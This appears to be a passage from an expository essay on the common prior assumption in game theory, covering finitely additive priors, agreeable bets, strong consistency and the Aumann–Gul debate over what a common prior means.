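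Each chain also has a favourable bet. Number its states …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and let the payments alternate between Anne and Bob as before. Their sizes can be …, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 3/2, 7/4, …, which rise from almost 0 at one end to almost 2 at the other. (The bet that Hellman and Levy print has payments that grow in both directions, so on one side people would expect losses.)

Anne and Bob thus have a favourable bet on every chain, but the common prior rules out a favourable bet on the whole space. To combine the separate bets, we would have to choose one state in each chain as number 0. If the chosen states formed an event with a probability, moving every choice one place along its chain would give another event with the same probability. Repeating this without end in both directions would give infinitely many events that do not overlap and together cover the whole space. Their equal probabilities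 would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. The combined payoffs therefore have no expected value under the common prior, and no measurable rule could specify the contract in advance.

Hellman and Levy show exactly when this can happen, for standard state spaces in which people give positive probability to the true state and consider at most countably many states possible. Suppose there is a common prior. Then almost every smallest self-contained part has its own common prior if and only if, leaving aside a set of parts with total probability zero, countably many events are enough to generate all the events that can be common knowledge. This condition is equivalent to being able to choose one state from each part measurably. When it holds, almost no part has a favourable bet, so the whole and its parts no longer conflict.

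One of their examples meets the condition even though the parts are infinite. A number is drawn from a normal distribution. Anne learns its size but not its sign, and Bob learns the size of the number plus 1. The part containing a number x consists of all numbers x + 2k and −x + 2k, where k is an integer. The interval from 0 to 1 contains exactly one number from each part, so it is easy to choose one state from each. (The paper gives the interval from 0 to 1/2, which misses half of the parts.) Each part is again a chain that is infinite in both directions, but the weights from the normal distribution fall quickly enough to have a finite total. Dividing the weights by that total gives a common prior for the part.

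## Restoring the equivalence with finitely additive priors

On Feinberg's chain, the distributions that nearly fit both people spread out along the chain and approach no probability distribution. They can, however, approach a charge, which is a probability that need only be finitely additive. Hellman and Pintér (2022) show that if charges can serve as priors, every type space has either a common prior or an agreeable bet, but never both.

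The theorem requires no topology on the state space and allows any number of states and people. If there are infinitely many people, each bet must involve only finitely many of them. The model has to specify which sets of states are events. The complement of an event and the union of any two events must also be events, but an infinite union of events need not be. A payoff is permitted if it takes finitely many values, each on an event, or if it is a uniform limit of such payoffs.

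A charge P is a prior for Anne if it obeys the law of total probability. If Anne always knows whether an event F has happened, then for every event E, the probability P gives to "E and F" must equal the integral over F, with respect to P, of the probability her types give E. A common prior then rules out agreeable bets by the usual averaging argument.

### Close on any finite list of bets

With finitely many states, Anne's priors are the weighted averages of her types. With infinitely many, we also have to include the limits of such averages, which depend on how we define closeness. The proof uses weak* closeness. A charge is in the weak* closure of a set if, for any finite list of permitted payoffs and any margin of error, some member of the set gives every payoff on the list the same expected value as the charge does, to within that margin.

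Take a charge on the whole numbers that gives every finite set probability 0 and the odd numbers probability 1/2. Suppose the list contains a ticket on the odd numbers and a ticket on the first hundred numbers. These are worth 1/2 and 1/1,000 under the uniform distribution over the first 100,000 numbers, and 1/2 and 0 under the charge. If we add a ticket on the first 100,000 numbers, the match fails, because that ticket is worth 1 under the distribution and 0 under the charge. A uniform distribution over many more numbers then comes close to the charge on all three tickets. No single uniform distribution is close to the charge on every payoff, but for any finite list of tickets like these, one of them is close enough.

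Hellman and Pintér prove that Anne's priors are exactly the weak* closure of the averages of her types. To approximate a prior on a finite list of payoffs, we sort her types into finitely many groups whose members nearly agree on the expected value of each payoff. We take one type from each group and weight it by the prior's probability for the group. Conversely, each type is a prior, and so are the averages of types and their limits. This is because the law of total probability is an equation between expected values of permitted payoffs, which still holds after we take averages and limits.

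### Why the gap comes back

The proof uses the fact that the set of all charges is weak* compact for any state space. This means that if a collection of weak* closed sets of charges has no common member, then some finite subcollection has none either.

To see where this comes from, we can treat a charge as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event. Finite additivity is a collection of rules, each of which links only finitely many of these numbers, such as the probabilities of E, of F and of "E or F" when E and F exclude each other. Limits preserve every such rule, but they can break countable additivity, which links infinitely many numbers. For example, if we put probability 1 on state n and let n grow, each single state has probability 0 in the limit, while the total stays at 1.

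In Samet's proof for finite spaces, the sets of priors are closed and bounded, so disjoint sets have a gap between them. Feinberg and Heifetz obtained the gap from the compactness of the state space. With finitely additive priors, the gap follows from the weak* compactness of the set of charges. On Feinberg's chain, Anne's and Bob's sets of countably additive priors are disjoint but arbitrarily close, and their weak* closures share a charge that gives every finite set probability zero.

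Charges (finitely additive set functions) also solve the duality problem that a hyperplane separating sets of bets may not correspond to any countably additive prior. Every continuous linear rule on bounded permitted payoffs comes from a charge, and every weak* continuous linear rule on charges comes from a permitted payoff. A hyperplane that separates sets of priors therefore always corresponds to a bet.

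Compactness also covers infinite groups of people. Suppose a prize is in one of infinitely many numbered boxes, and there is one person for each number. Person n can tell all the boxes apart except n and n + 1, and if the prize is in either of those, she is certain it is in box n + 1. Her priors are the charges that give box n probability zero. Any finite group has an ordinary common prior, which puts all its weight on a box far along the row. The whole group has no countably additive common prior, because every box would need probability zero. It has no agreeable bet either, because a bet involves only finitely many people, and they would all agree on where the prize is if it were in a box far enough along the row. A charge that gives every box probability zero is a common prior for the whole group.

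### From separate cones to a bet

Now suppose a type space has no common prior. By compactness, we can find finitely many people, numbered 1 to n, who have no common prior among themselves. For each person, take the cone of all non-negative multiples of her priors. The cones have only zero in common, because we could scale any nonzero shared member into a common prior.

Set person 1 aside. Let X contain every list that takes one member from each of the other people's cones, and let Y contain every list that repeats one of person 1's priors n − 1 times. These sets are convex and disjoint, X is closed and Y is compact, so strong separation gives payoffs g₂, …, gₙ and a number c such that

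x₂·g₂ + … + xₙ·gₙ > c > p·g₂ + … + p·gₙ

for every list in X and every prior p of person 1. The left-hand side is zero when every x is zero, so c is negative. It also follows that none of persons 2 to n ever expects a loss from her payoff. If one of her priors gave it a negative expected value, large multiples of that prior, which are in her cone, would push the left-hand side below c.

Person 1 receives −(g₂ + … + gₙ), so the payoffs sum to zero. She expects to gain more than |c|, but the others may only break even. She therefore pays them |c|/2 in total at every state, split equally. Since probabilities sum to 1, a constant payment changes expected values by that amount. Person 1 still expects to gain more than |c|/2, and each of the others expects to gain at least |c|/(2(n − 1)). The smaller of these amounts is a positive floor on everyone's expected gain, so the bet is agreeable.

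This proof includes the finite theorem as a special case. Under Feinberg and Heifetz's conditions, one of the common priors is countably additive, so their result is stronger.

### Nearly common priors and the size of bets

The June 2020 working paper by Hellman and Pintér also contains a graded version. A charge is an ε-common prior if everyone has a prior within distance ε of it, measured by adding up absolute differences in probability, as for ε-priors on countable spaces. A bet is ε-agreeable if, at every state, everyone's expected gain exceeds by some fixed margin ε times the largest amount she could win or lose. According to the paper, for each ε there is either an ε-common prior or an ε-agreeable bet, but not both.

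One half of this is correct, namely that an ε-common prior rules out ε-agreeable bets. By the same bound as for ε-priors on countable spaces, such a bet would give everyone a positive expected payoff under that prior, which is impossible.

The other half fails when ε is positive. Suppose Anne gives rain a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.6, and neither will learn anything. Their distributions over rain and no rain are 0.6 apart, so an ε-common prior exists only if ε is at least 0.3. In the best bet for its size, Bob pays Anne 1 if it rains and she pays him 3 if it does not. Each expects to gain 0.6, which is 0.2 times the largest payment. If ε is 0.25, they have neither an ε-common prior nor an ε-agreeable bet.

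The equivalence fails because adding a constant to a payoff can change its largest value without changing what people disagree about. For two people, it holds if we measure the size of a bet by half the gap between a person's best and worst payoffs. In this example, half the gap is 2, and 0.6/2 gives the missing 0.3.

Hellman and Pintér also show that a common prior exists exactly when an ε-common prior exists for every positive ε. This connects charges with the three levels of consistency that Lehrer and Samet defined for countable state spaces. The weakest level, weak consistency, requires a countably additive ε-prior for every positive ε, and it also holds exactly when no bet is agreeable. So if every set of states is an event, a common charge exists exactly when beliefs are weakly consistent. On countable spaces, the 2022 theorem can therefore be read without charges, as a statement about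 countably additive distributions that come arbitrarily close to being a prior for every agent.

### Money pumps

In later work, Hellman and Pintér extend the money-pump theorems to charges. For one person, every charge is either a prior or a money pump. The proof is the same as with finitely many states, except that we separate the charge from the weak* closure of the averages of her types.

This applies to the example in which Anne learned a number but not the letter paired with it. She and Bob had both conditioned the same charge, which gave the letter B a probability of 1/2, but all of Anne's types gave it probability zero. She will therefore promise, for nothing in return, to pay 1 if the letter is B, and someone who holds the original charge expects to gain 1/2 from her promise.

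For several people, either a common prior exists or every charge is a money pump, but not both. The argument is the same as for finitely many states, except that it uses the one-person theorem for charges instead of the finite version.

When there is no common prior, an outsider can again make a sure profit by charging fees for an agreeable bet. However, an outsider may also profit at every state from people who do have a common prior in the new sense. On the 50–50 chain, Anne and Bob had a bounded bet with expected gains that shrank towards zero along the chain. If an outsider charges each of them exactly what they expect to gain, neither expects a loss, and the outsider collects 13/8 in state 1, 3/16 in state 2, 3/32 in state 3, and half the previous amount in each later state. This profit is positive in every state, but its expected value is 0 under a finitely additive probability that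 gives every finite set probability zero, so the definition does not count these fees as a money pump.

### Weight on no particular state

A common charge can be a very weak form of common prior. On Feinberg's chain it gives every cell probability zero, so we cannot recover anyone's type in any cell by conditioning the charge on that cell. The common prior in the five-box example gave probability zero to four of the boxes, whereas this charge gives probability zero to each individual state, although the states together have probability 1.

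Such a prior does not always exist. Consider the chain on which the higher state of each pair is always twice as likely as the lower, and suppose that every set of states is an event. Bob's pairs begin with an odd number, so all his types, and therefore all his priors, give the odd numbers probability 1/3. Anne recognises state 1, and her pairs begin with an even number, so she gives the odd numbers 2/3 in every pair. A common prior that gave state 1 no weight would therefore have to give the odd numbers both 1/3 and 2/3. A common prior that gave state 1 some weight would have to give each later state twice as much as the one before, which is impossible. There is therefore no common prior, which is consistent with the agreeable bet on this chain.

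But the result depends on which sets of states count as events. Suppose only finite sets and their complements do, which excludes "the number is odd". Then the charge that assigns 0 to every finite set and 1 to every complement of a finite set is a common prior. The agreeable bet is no longer permitted, because its payoffs alternate in sign forever, while permitted payoffs must converge as the numbers grow. This charge is in effect the distribution that puts probability 1 on an added state ∞, which also gave every chain a common prior.

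Hellman and Pintér stress that nobody has to have started with the charge and updated it. People's types can all be countably additive, and the theorem tests only whether those types fit together. This answers the complaint that a reasonable person would not hold such a prior. It also weakens the case for calling the charge a "common prior", because nobody could have arrived at their beliefs by conditioning a charge that gives every cell probability zero.

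### A bet in every room

Another example from the working paper shows how much disagreement can count as consistent under the theorem. Put concretely, suppose a coin lies in one of infinitely many numbered rooms. Anne and Bob know which room it is in, but neither has seen the coin. In every room, Anne is certain that it shows heads and Bob is certain that it shows tails.

In any one room, Bob could pay Anne 1 for heads and she could pay him 1 for tails, and each would expect to gain 1. But the events in this example are again only the finite sets of states and their complements, so "heads" is not an event, although "heads in room 7" is. A permitted payoff must be nearly constant outside some finite set of states, so in all but finitely many rooms a contract pays Anne nearly the same for heads as for tails. Bob expects to lose about as much in those rooms as she expects to gain. So no bet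 is agreeable on the whole space, and the charge that gives every finite set probability zero is a common prior.

This could not happen with finitely many rooms, because a common prior would have to give some room positive probability, and conditioning on that room would give a common prior for it. Here every room has probability zero, so the common prior for the whole need not yield a common prior for any of them. A similar problem arose with countably additive probabilities in the case of the dial and coin, because no measurable rule could combine the bets on separate chains.

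If we add the event "heads" and the events that we can then form from it, the obvious bet becomes permitted in all rooms at once. Anne and Bob no longer have a common prior, because Anne's priors give heads probability 1 and Bob's give it 0, although their beliefs about the coin in each room have not changed.

The list of events is arguably a substantive part of the model, since it specifies which contracts people can write and which questions they have opinions about. If nobody can write a contract on heads in general, then Anne and Bob have no agreeable bet covering every room. On this view, "consistent" describes beliefs and contracts together. Someone who wants to know whether the beliefs themselves clash should include every event that people could reasonably describe.

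Even when every set of states is an event, a common prior for the whole state space can coexist with an agreeable bet in every room. Suppose that in room n Anne gives heads a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2n), while Bob always gives it 1/2. They have an agreeable bet in each room, but for stakes of a given size, the gain they can both expect shrinks towards zero as n grows. No bet with bounded payoffs can therefore give both of them at least some fixed positive expected gain in every room, so by the theorem a common charge exists. This conclusion is easier to accept here because Anne's and Bob's probabilities converge as n grows.

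### Finite approximations

Charges with infinite support are hard to handle, so Hellman and Pintér ask how much we can learn from finite models. They first show that a common prior exists exactly when, for every finite list of payoffs and every margin of error, some distribution over finitely many states gives expected payoffs within that margin of those given by some prior of each person. On the 50–50 chain, uniform distributions over longer and longer initial stretches provide these approximations.

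They then approximate the type space itself with finite models. Each state of a model stands for a state of the infinite space, and people in the model must be able to recognise at least the same events. For a chosen list of payoffs, the expected values under their types must also be nearly right at every state of the model. The infinite type space has a common prior if such models exist for every finite group of people, every finite list of payoffs and every margin of error, and if the models have common priors that are as nearly exact as we like.

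By the theorem, if there were no common prior, some finite group would have an agreeable bet, which we can scale so that every payoff is between −1 and 1. Suppose each member expects to gain at least a > 0. In a finite model that is accurate to within a/3, each would still expect to gain at least 2a/3 from the same bet. But if the priors in the model differ by less than a/3 in the expected value of every payoff between −1 and 1, the members cannot all expect to gain that much, because the payoffs sum to zero.

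The converse fails, because some type spaces with a common prior have no accurate finite models. Hellman and Pintér's example is Feinberg's chain. A finite model can represent only finitely many of the chain's states, so there is a highest one, N. In the chain, either Anne or Bob cannot tell N from N + 1, and gives each a probability of at least 1/3. The model lacks N + 1, so in it that person must be certain of N. That person's probability that the state is odd-numbered is then 0 or 1, which is wrong by at least 1/3.

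This failure occurs with ordinary priors as well as with charges. The same argument applies to the chain on which the lower state is always twice as likely, whose common prior is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Truncating that chain omits very little probability, but the definition requires accurate beliefs at every state of the model, including the last.

Hellman and Pintér offer the coin in the rooms as a second way for the converse to fail. A model that keeps any finite number of rooms reproduces Anne's and Bob's beliefs exactly but has no common prior, even approximately. This shows that finite pieces of a consistent type space can be wholly inconsistent, but it is not a counterexample to the converse, because other finite models also meet the definition. Given any finite list of permitted payoffs, each payoff on the list is nearly the same for heads as for tails in all but finitely many rooms. If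 we keep just one of those rooms and let Anne and Bob both think heads and tails equally likely, the model has a common prior, and their expected values for everything on the list are still nearly right.

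## Consistency that no prior can express

With finitely many states, people have no acceptable bet exactly when a common prior with full support exists. Sometimes no such prior can exist when there are infinitely many states, even if people agree about everything.

In an example from Hellman and Pintér, the state is a number between 0 and 1, which Anne and Bob always know. They have the same type at every state, so whatever one expects to gain from a bet, the other expects to lose, and no bet is acceptable to both. Yet no probability distribution gives positive weight to every type. At most ten numbers can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability, while there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

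We can't just drop the requirement of positive weight. Suppose that if the number is exactly 1/2, there is a hidden coin, which Anne is certain shows heads and Bob is certain shows tails. The uniform distribution is still a common prior, because it gives this case probability zero, but Anne and Bob can bet on the coin. A good condition has to rule out their beliefs about the coin and allow their beliefs at every other number, although the uniform distribution gives each of those numbers probability zero too.

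### From positive weights to a cone

One repair is to require that each type get positive weight from some common prior, which may differ from type to type. In the first example, the distribution that puts all its weight on a number x is a common prior, and it gives positive weight to the types at x. With finitely many types, averaging these priors would give one with full support. Hellman and Pintér prove that this condition rules out acceptable bets. But it is stricter than necessary, because Feinberg's chain has no acceptable bet even though no common prior there gives positive weight to any type.

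The condition they settle on is an infinite form of Stiemke's theorem. For two people with finitely many types, Stiemke's positive multipliers are weights that make the sum of Anne's types equal the sum of Bob's. In the four-box example, if everyone thinks the two boxes they cannot tell apart equally likely, weights of 1 will do:

(1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) = (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) + (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

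Moving Anne's second type to the other side gives an equation for her first type alone:

(1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) = (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) + (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) − (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).

Her first type is now a non-negative combination of Bob's types minus a non-negative combination of her own other types. All such differences form a cone. If every type of each person lies in the matching cone, we have one equation per type. With finitely many types, we can add these equations to get a positive multiplier for every type. With infinitely many types, the sum may not exist, but each individual equation still makes sense.

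Hellman and Pintér therefore require every type to lie in its cone, or to be a limit of members of the cone. They measure closeness as before, by the expected values of any finite list of permitted payoffs. With more than two people, the cone contains lists, as in Samet's proof. Each list has one entry for each of the other people, built from that person's priors, and we subtract a combination of Anne's other types from every entry. Beliefs that meet the condition are "strongly consistent". (Lehrer and Samet use this name for the mere existence of a common prior.)

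In a finite space, the cones are already closed, so the equations hold exactly. Adding them up and scaling the result gives a common prior with weight on every type, which is a point in the relative interior of everyone's set of priors. The new condition is therefore the same as the old one when the state space is finite. It also fails, as it should, in the example where Bob was certain that the prize was in box 1 or box 4. Anne had a type (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), but all of Bob's types and all her other types give boxes 2 and 3 probability zero, so no combination of them approximates it.

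### Why the condition matches acceptable bets

The February 2026 version of *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* proves that beliefs are strongly consistent exactly when no acceptable bet exists. The paper works with countably additive beliefs, and its supplement states the same theorem for charges.

For two people, the proof separates a point from a closed cone, as in Farkas' theorem. Suppose one of Anne's types lies outside its closed cone. Then some payoff f has a positive expected value under that type and an expected value of at most zero for every member of the cone. The cone contains each of Bob's types, so none of them expects a gain from f, and it contains minus each of Anne's other types, so none of those expects a loss. If Bob pays f to Anne, nobody ever expects a loss, and Anne expects a gain when she has the type we started with.

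Conversely, suppose that one of Anne's types is in its closed cone and that nobody expects a loss when Bob pays her f. Then the expected value of f is at most zero for every member of the cone, and limits preserve this inequality. The type therefore cannot expect a gain.

The no-betting theorem needed charges because its common prior had to come from a limit. Here the limit is a type that somebody already has, so nothing new has to exist. People can therefore be strongly consistent without a countably additive common prior, as in Feinberg's chain.

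The finite proof does not work for these spaces because it compares relative interiors, and the sets of priors in Hellman and Pintér's examples have empty relative interiors. Only some pairs of such sets can be properly separated.

### Three chains with the same prior

Their three examples, all with the cells of the email game, are Feinberg's chain, the 50–50 chain and a chain that reverses the exceptions in Feinberg's. In this third chain, Anne thinks the higher state twice as likely as the lower in the pairs that begin at 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. If only finite sets and their complements are events, each of the three chains has the same single common prior, the charge that gives finite sets probability 0 and their complements probability 1.

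To look for an acceptable bet, suppose Bob pays Anne 1 in state 1, and the direction of payment alternates from each state to the next. Each payment after the first is just large enough that the person who cannot tell that state from the previous one expects to break even. Anne then gains 1 in state 1, and otherwise neither person expects to gain or lose in any state.

| Chain | Payments in states 1, 2, 3, … | Acceptable bet if only finite sets and their complements are events | Acceptable bet if every set of states is an event |
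|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg's | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, … | No | No |
| 50–50 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | No | Yes |
| Reversed | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, … | Yes | Yes |

On Feinberg's chain the payments double without limit, so no bounded bet works. On the reversed chain they halve, and Anne's payoffs are 1, −1, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/4 and so on. These converge to zero, so the bet is permissible even with the short list of events. Anne can also share her gain if we multiply the payment in state n by 2 − 1/2ⁿ. Everyone then expects a gain at every state, although the gains shrink towards zero along the chain. Both people therefore have a reason to bet, whereas Bob's free promise about boxes 2 and 3 depended on his indifference.

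The cones show the same difference. We compute weights along a chain as before, starting from 1. We then add up the weights on Bob's first m pairs and subtract the weights on Anne's pairs, from states 2 and 3 up to states 2m − 2 and 2m − 1. This leaves only a weight of 1 on state 1, which is Anne's type there, and the weight on state 2m. On Feinberg's chain, the weight on state 2m shrinks to zero as m grows, so Anne's type is a limit of members of the chain's cone. On the reversed chain, that weight grows as fast as the payments in the bet shrink, so its product with Anne's payoff in state 2m is always −1, which cancels her gain in state 1.

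A single prior therefore fits all three chains and cannot be used to determine which of them allow an acceptable bet. This remains true if every set of states counts as an event. Each chain then has many common priors, but they are the same for all three. The states just after Anne's exceptions lie further and further apart, and beyond them come longer and longer stretches in which neighbouring states are equally likely. Any common prior must therefore give the set of those states the same probability as the set shifted along by one place, by two places, and so on. Since these sets barely overlap, this probability must be zero. The chains differ only in their exceptions, which therefore do not affect which priors are common.

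Hellman and Pintér conclude that even a family of priors cannot express strong consistency. This claim is stronger than the example with numbers between 0 and 1 supports, because in that example the family of distributions that are each certain of one number does express strong consistency.

### One chain, two verdicts

Beliefs on the 50–50 chain have a common prior in both the paper and the supplement, but they are strongly consistent only in the supplement. The supplement uses a single chain whose events are the finite sets and their complements. A permitted payoff must then converge as the state number grows, so a payoff that alternates between 1 and −1 is not permitted.

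In the paper, all beliefs must be countably additive, so a single 50–50 chain would have no common prior. Hellman and Pintér take uncountably many copies of the chain, one for each number between 0 and 1. The events are the countable sets and their complements. The only common prior gives countable sets probability 0 and their complements probability 1. It is countably additive because a countable union of countable sets is countable. Since each copy is a countable set, a bet can alternate forever on one copy and pay nothing on the others. This bet is acceptable, so the beliefs are not strongly consistent.

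The change comes from the leftover in the cone. On the 50–50 chain, the leftover is a weight of 1 on state 2m. Subtracting 1/2 from each state in Anne's next pair leaves 1/2 on state 2m and −1/2 on state 2m + 1. When m is large, any convergent payoff has nearly the same value in these two states, so the leftover is worth almost nothing and Anne's type counts as a limit. Under the alternating payoff, the leftover is worth −1 however large m is.

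Anne's and Bob's odds within each pair are the same in both settings. As with the coin in the rooms, the settings differ in which contracts people can write, here in whether a contract can depend on the number being odd. The verdicts on the other two chains hold in both settings, because one has no bounded bet at all and the other has a bet that even the short list permits. I would therefore base the case against priors on those two chains.

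### The stage before anyone learns anything

If a prior does not settle which bets people will accept, we may ask what a common prior is. Economists had argued about this long before these examples. In 1987 Aumann claimed that correlated equilibrium is unavoidable for anyone with a Bayesian view of the world. His proof assumed a common prior over everything relevant to the game, including the players' own actions.

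Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, illustrates the theorem with a game in which Anne and Bob can each yield or fight. Both get 4 if both yield, and nothing if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose their common prior gives probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes in which at least one of them yields. If Anne yields, she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or fight, so she expects 2.5 from either choice. If she fights, she is certain that he will yield, so she expects 5 from fighting and 4 from yielding. The same is true of Bob, so neither ever expects to gain by switching.

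Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that neither of two ways to read such a model supports Aumann's claim. On one reading, a state records what people believe about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Suppose it is raining and Anne knows it. The model still needs states in which it is dry, because Bob cannot rule them out, but Anne may never have been in doubt. If she never was, the question of what she believed before she learned anything refers to a time that never existed. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, raise the same concern about every notion that relies on a prior stage.

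On the other reading, an earlier stage really existed. Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian. In the standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, a person's probabilities come from her choices between acts and concern matters her choice does not affect. Aumann's prior also covers her own acts. In the game above, Anne's opinion of what Bob will do depends on what she does herself. Guarino and Tsakas (2021) report that this dependence conflicts with the usual Bayesian view that beliefs change only when new information arrives. A defender can answer that Anne did receive information, such as a private signal telling her to fight, but then the account must include that signal.

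Aumann answered Gul in the same year. He had long held that a common prior expresses the idea that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. The best case for this view is that it needs no earlier stage, because the no-betting theorem turns the idea into a property of present beliefs, which we can check without asking where those beliefs came from. Hédoin judges Aumann's defence "purely formal", since it is hard to say what the assumption means apart from the mathematics. Gul's objection seems right about history, but it is much weaker against someone who uses "common prior" only as a name for beliefs that fit together. That person would still have to explain why beliefs *should* fit together.

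### Agreement about everything that is public

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to give that account. They start with people who know each other's beliefs completely, for whom having a common prior just means having the same beliefs. When people know less about each other, Bonanno and Nehring require only the public aspects of their beliefs to be equal.

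They use an example of Gul's. Anne can see whether it is raining. Bob cannot, and his probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the weather, Anne thinks these two equally likely. No common prior fits these beliefs, yet there is no event, apart from the certain one, for which both people's probabilities are public. Aumann's agreement theorem therefore finds nothing wrong. But consider a quantity with these values, scaled up here to whole numbers:

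| | Bob's probability for rain is 0.4 | Bob's probability for rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Anne expects 11 in either row. Bob expects 0.6 × 20 = 12 in the left column and (22 + 2)/2 = 12 in the right. Their disagreement about the quantity is therefore public.

An aspect of someone's beliefs can be a probability, an expected value, or the set of acts that they think best. Bonanno and Nehring require that if two distributions agree on an aspect, every mixture of them must agree on it too. This excludes "how sure she is" as an aspect. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Anne has not, it is public that he is certain and she is not, but they have different information and do not disagree. Under this restriction, two people agree on every public aspect of their beliefs if and only if they have a common prior for the states that matter at the true state.

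This prior may give the true state zero probability. In another of their examples, a game theorist knows how to spell "Harsanyi", while a colleague is sure that it is "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees. The only common prior gives the wrong spelling probability 1. To guarantee a common prior that gives the true state positive probability, we must also assume that nobody is mistaken and that this is common belief. Bonanno and Nehring point out that these assumptions concern the relation between beliefs and facts, so they go beyond consistency.

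Bonanno and Nehring acknowledge a serious gap in their account. Equality of beliefs is a relation between two people. When Anne, Bob and Carol disagreed about three boxes, each pair had a common prior, so no two of them disagreed publicly about anything. Detecting the conflict among all three requires giving each person a different payoff, with the payoffs summing to zero. This is again a bet, and Bonanno and Nehring doubt whether it makes sense without implicitly appealing to an earlier stage.

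### What the prior itself means

Hellman and Pintér report another of Klaus Nehring's complaints about the no-betting theorem, that it establishes when a common prior exists but gives that prior no meaning. If Anne and Bob have no agreeable bet, we know they have a common prior, but not what it means for that prior to give rain a probability of 0.45.

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, offers a test that does provide a meaning. We ask Anne what she expects a share to return, then ask Bob what he expects Anne's answer to be, then ask Anne what she expects Bob's answer to be, and so on forever. We then ask a second sequence of questions, starting with Bob. Samet assumes that there are finitely many states, all of them connected, and that everybody gives the true state positive probability. Every such sequence of answers then converges to a number that is common knowledge. A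 common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, the limit doesn't depend on the order in which we ask, provided that we keep returning to everyone. The limit is then the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

The answers converge because each new one is an average of earlier ones, so the highest possible answer keeps falling and the lowest keeps rising until they meet. If there is a common prior, it is an average of each person's types, so taking a person's expectation doesn't change the expected value under the prior. The limit must therefore equal that value.

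In Gul's example, the sequences settle quickly for a ticket that pays 1 if it is raining and Bob's probability for rain is 0.4. Anne values the ticket at 1/2 if it is raining and at 0 if not. Bob therefore expects her value to be 0.2 or 0.25, and Anne expects his answer to be 0.225. If we start with Bob instead, he values the ticket at 0.4 or 0, and Anne expects his value to be 0.2. Further questions change neither 0.225 nor 0.2, and because these numbers differ, there is no common prior.

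Hellman's *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (2011) extends the test to certain compact spaces, using running averages of the answers instead of the answers themselves. The method can fail without compactness, and his example is the 50–50 chain. If we combine Anne's and Bob's types into one step of a random process, a distribution that the step leaves unchanged would have to give every state the same probability.

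Nehring (2001), in *Common priors under incomplete information*, proposes a different condition, mutual calibration, and argues that it is a more transparent and more basic form of Harsanyi's doctrine. If Bob expects a quantity to fall short of Anne's estimate, he expects her to be disappointed. Mutual calibration rules out his expecting this at every state. Gul's example violates the condition. Anne's estimate is always 11 and Bob's is always 12, so he always expects her to be pleasantly surprised and she always expects him to be disappointed.

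Unlike agreement between pairs, the condition extends naturally to more people, because it also rules out Carol expecting, at every state, that Bob expects Anne to be disappointed. The three-box example violates it. Anne always estimates the quantity with values (0, 1, −2) at 0. Bob expects 1 if the prize is in box 2 and −4/3 otherwise. Carol expects Bob's answer to be −4/3 if the prize is in box 3 and 2/3 × (−4/3) + 1/3 × 1 = −5/9 otherwise, so her answer is negative wherever the prize is. With a common prior, the gap between the quantity and Anne's estimate would average zero, and so would Bob's expectation of that gap and Carol's expectation of Bob's answer.

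I think this is the best answer to Gul, because it refers only to present beliefs, involves no bets and works for any number of people. A reasonable person might also accept it for its own sake. If I can publicly predict the direction of your error, one of us has failed to use the other's opinion.

These tests still concern whether a common prior exists, so they cannot distinguish Feinberg's chain from the reversed one. If a payoff converges along either chain, Samet's repeated expectations of it all tend to its limit, which is its expected value under the shared charge. The sequence recovers the prior correctly, but the prior does not determine whether there is an acceptable bet.

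Hellman and Pintér take this as evidence for a third reading of type spaces, in which a type space is only a collection of beliefs and need not specify what people believe about each other's beliefs. In one of their examples, Bob's type is a whole number, and he gives a certain fact positive probability only if his number is even. Because "even" is not an event in the model, Anne has no belief about whether he does. In the January 2025 version of their work, Hellman and Pintér called the stage before anyone learns anything "not only meaningless but nonsensical". In the 2026 version, they say more mildly that it is best not to treat the stage as a basic part of the model.

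The examples support only the milder statement. Conditioning the shared charge does not produce anyone's types, so people who had started from it would also have needed opinions about what to believe in each cell. The chains differ in exactly those opinions. Such an earlier stage is conceivable, but a distribution over states would describe only part of it.
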